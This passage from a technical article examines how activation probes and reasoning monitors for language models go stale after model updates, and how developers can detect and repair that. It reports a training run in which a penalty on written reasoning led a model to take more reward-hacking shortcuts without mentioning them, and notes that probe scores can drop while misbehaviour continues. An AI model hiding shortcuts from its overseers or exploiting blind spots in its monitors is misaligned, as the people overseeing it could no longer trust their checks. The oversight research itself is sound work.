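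"In the wild" in the paper's subtitle refers to kinds of attack that the probe had not seen in training, not to production traffic. Here too, averages hid opposite effects on different datasets. For the Llama model, an instruction simply to read the message carefully seemed to have no effect on average, but it helped on two datasets and cut the AUROC on a third from 83% to 63%.

David and Fomin say the classification instruction improves ranking rather than calibration. Adding the instruction changes the probe's input activations, so a developer who adopts it has to retrain the probe and then refit every threshold and score map that depends on the probe.

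## Monitors left unchanged while the monitored model is updated

Updating the monitored model changes a probe's inputs even if users keep sending the same requests, because the new weights produce different activations. A probe is stale if it worked on the old model and does worse on the new one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often routine updates make probes stale.

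### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes had four tasks: recognising harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar. Duan calls the last one the refusal monitor. Each probe read the activations of the prompt's last token at one of six layers.

Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. The three add-ons were for general instructions, safety refusals and removing personal information, and Duan tested each both separate from the model and merged into it. The twelfth used QLoRA to train a safety add-on for a quantised model.

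With five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and sample. Duan fixed the criteria for staleness before the full run, defining a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least five points and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes that started at an AUROC of 0.75 or higher counted.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC (points) | Large drops | Failures |
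|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, basic (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.2 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.6 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.6 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the add-on made almost no difference, so the change in weights caused the staleness, not how the model was served. But the 1,680 fine-tuned combinations make the evidence look broader than it is, because they all come from eight add-ons, four per model, and probes on neighbouring layers of one model tend to fail together.

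The tasks differed as much as the updates. The next table includes both quantised and fine-tuned models.

| Task | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC (points) | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms (points) | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −8.9 | −6.7 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −2.4 | −10.0 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −1.4 | −11.7 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
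| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.5 | −3.3 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of these combinations are quantised models, where probe performance barely changed. With fine-tuning alone, performance dropped sharply for at least 82% of the personal-information probes, compared with at most 12% of the refusal probes. The personal-information probes also started closest to the failure line. Duan suggests that they rely on a narrow feature of the text that fine-tuning easily displaces, and one of the add-ons directly retrained how the model handles such text. But the safety add-ons did not have the same effect on the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour does not always make its probe stale.

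The high-stakes probes had a median AUROC loss of only 1.4 points, but at a 1% false alarm rate they lost 11.7 points of detection. (Duan built this dataset from templates, so its exact figures may not apply to real traffic.)

Other studies found both better and worse results. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes that detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to those models' successors, which were chat models and reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. Changes in AUROC ranged from −1.1 to +2.7 points on XSTest, the prompt set behind Duan's refusal monitor, and were similarly small on a second prompt set.

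Tsatsos's results may differ from those of Duan's harmful-request probes partly because the probes read different positions. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes reading the text itself transferred well between base and post-trained models, but probes reading the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the answer, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text.

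Refusal probes are not always stable either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals and tested probes on XSTest. Their probes use the angles between a prompt's activations and those of fixed reference prompts (anchors). Single-layer versions lost 4 to 13 points on average, while versions combining six layers lost 0.1 to 4.2 points and were also more stable than standard probes.

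### What this means for a routed monitor

If each route has its own probe, one update can break some routes and leave others almost unaffected. Across Duan's four tasks, weighted equally as routes, the median losses average 3.3 points. That is below the five-point threshold for a large drop, even though the personal-information route lost 8.9 points.

A router that reads the monitored model's activations, answers or actions can also become outdated, because the update changes its inputs. A router that reads only the user's text doesn't have this problem.

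In the two-type example, suppose an update lowers the share of coding cases that the router classifies correctly from 90% to 75%, and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 high-scoring cases, the chat route now receives 50 coding cases instead of 20, and its harm rate rises from 5.9% to 7.2%. The coding route's share of traffic falls from 22% to 19%. A developer who mistook this fall for a change in the mix of cases, and corrected for it using the router's old error rates, would lower the chat route's estimated harm rate to 5.7% instead of raising it.

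### Realigning activations without labels

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the old probes' directions no longer matched it. Realignment is meant to correct this mismatch without new labels.

1. Collect prompts that nobody has labelled, separate from the test prompts.
2. Run each prompt through the old and the updated model, and record both activations at the layer the probe reads.
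3. Fit a map $A$ that turns the updated model's activations into the old model's as closely as possible. Probes for different tasks at the same layer can share it.
4. For each new input $x$, apply the map first and then the frozen probe $h$, so that the score is $h(A\,\phi'(x))$, where $\phi'(x)$ is the updated model's activation.

The developer needs the old model, or stored activations from it, to make the pairs.

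Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that were stale enough to need repair. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The personal-information probes had lost 13 to 15 points, and realignment brought their AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching each prompt with itself.

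These results show only that realignment restores ranking. If realignment reproduced the old activations exactly, the old threshold and score map would also work again, but no real realignment is exact. Suppose scores for harmless cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scores for harmful cases are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation, and the old threshold allows 5% false alarms. If realignment shrinks every score by 10%, the AUROC stays the same, but the false alarm rate falls to 3.4% and the detection rate falls from 80% to 75%.

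A monitor's threshold can also fail even when the monitor still ranks prompts well without any repair. In Tsatsos's second prompt set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, though AUROC never fell by more than 1.5 points.

Realignment has not been shown to work for misbehaviour monitors when an update changes the model's behaviour. All four of Duan's tasks concern the prompt, so the right answer is the same for the old and updated models. But if an update makes an agent start deleting files in situations where it previously didn't, a map that recreates the old model's activations may also lead the monitor to score the agent as harmless, as before. The developer would need labelled examples from the updated agent.

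Recomputing reference points does not dependably fix the problem either. When Bakker and Louizos passed their anchors through the updated model, the single-layer probes often improved, but the six-layer probes often got worse. In one setting, the six-layer probes' loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

### Predicting which monitors to check first

Duan also trained models to predict how each probe's AUROC will change before anyone tests the probe on the updated model. The inputs are the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and measures of how well the old activations separate the two classes. The training data are the AUROC losses measured after other updates.

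Duan tested the learned predictor in new situations by leaving out one group at a time and comparing the predicted order of losses with the actual order. The baseline used average losses from similar combinations. For an unseen family of updates, the predictor's rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the baseline. The improvement was smaller for an unseen task (from 0.62 to 0.67), which is the situation of a developer adding a new route, and smallest for an unseen model (from 0.64 to 0.67). The unseen-model test is weak because the study included only two models.

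If a developer has time to check only 30% of the probes, the learned ranking finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. Duan recommends using it to decide the order of checks, not to skip any. The method predicts losses in how well a probe ranks cases, so a route with a low predicted loss can still have the wrong threshold.

Tsatsos found no clear relation between how far the activations moved and how much the monitor's performance changed, so this distance may not be a reliable warning signal. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 1.1 points.

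### A penalty on written reasoning

Monitors that read text can also become outdated. Many of them read the model's written reasoning, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. The value of reading the reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing.

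Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended) to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, these terms stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

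Google's figures do not include a monitor's scores, but they allow an inference about a score fitted before the change. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases contained shortcuts at first, and this number grew by the same 26%. Suppose also that the monitor gives a high score to every shortcut the model mentions and a low score to everything else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
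| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 64% |
| Harm rate among low-scoring cases | 0.11% | 0.46% |

The old score map would still give low-scoring cases a risk of 0.11%, about a quarter of the true rate. Alarms would become slightly less common even though shortcuts had become more common, so an operator who watched only the alarm count would see an apparent improvement. The false alarm rate would not change, so a check on harmless cases would not reveal the problem. If the score depends on how often suspicious terms appear, some of the 80 mentioned shortcuts could also drop below the threshold.

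A probe has a similar weakness if developers train a model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and tests refitting the probe after each model update.

### What to measure on each route after an update

The developer can start by running a stored set of cases through the monitor twice, once with the old model and once with the updated one. Because the cases are identical, a change in users' requests can't explain any difference in the results. The developer would first count how many cases change route, broken down by true type where reviewers have recorded it. In the example above, this count would show directly that the router now recognises 75% of coding cases instead of 90%.

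The same run gives two scores for each case. The developer can compare the two score distributions for each route, especially near the alarm threshold, and count how many known harmless cases now cross it. This detects a shift in scores like the one on Tsatsos's alarming but harmless prompts. Setting a new threshold then requires enough harmless cases on every route, as in the audit of tool suites.

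Stored cases contain the old model's answers and actions, so they can't reveal new behaviour. The developer has to collect fresh cases from the updated model, record the route shares and scores again, and have reviewers label a random sample from each route. The sample must include low-scoring cases, because the unmentioned shortcuts would be among them. Reviewers would have to check about 1,200 low-scoring cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.11% to 0.46% at the 5% significance level. They also need to label high-scoring cases to test whether a given score still corresponds to the same harm rate.

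If the router has changed, the developer should fix it first, because any change to the router alters the mix of cases on every route. The developer should then realign or retrain any probe that no longer ranks cases well. Thresholds and score maps should be adjusted last, because each earlier repair changes the scores they depend on.
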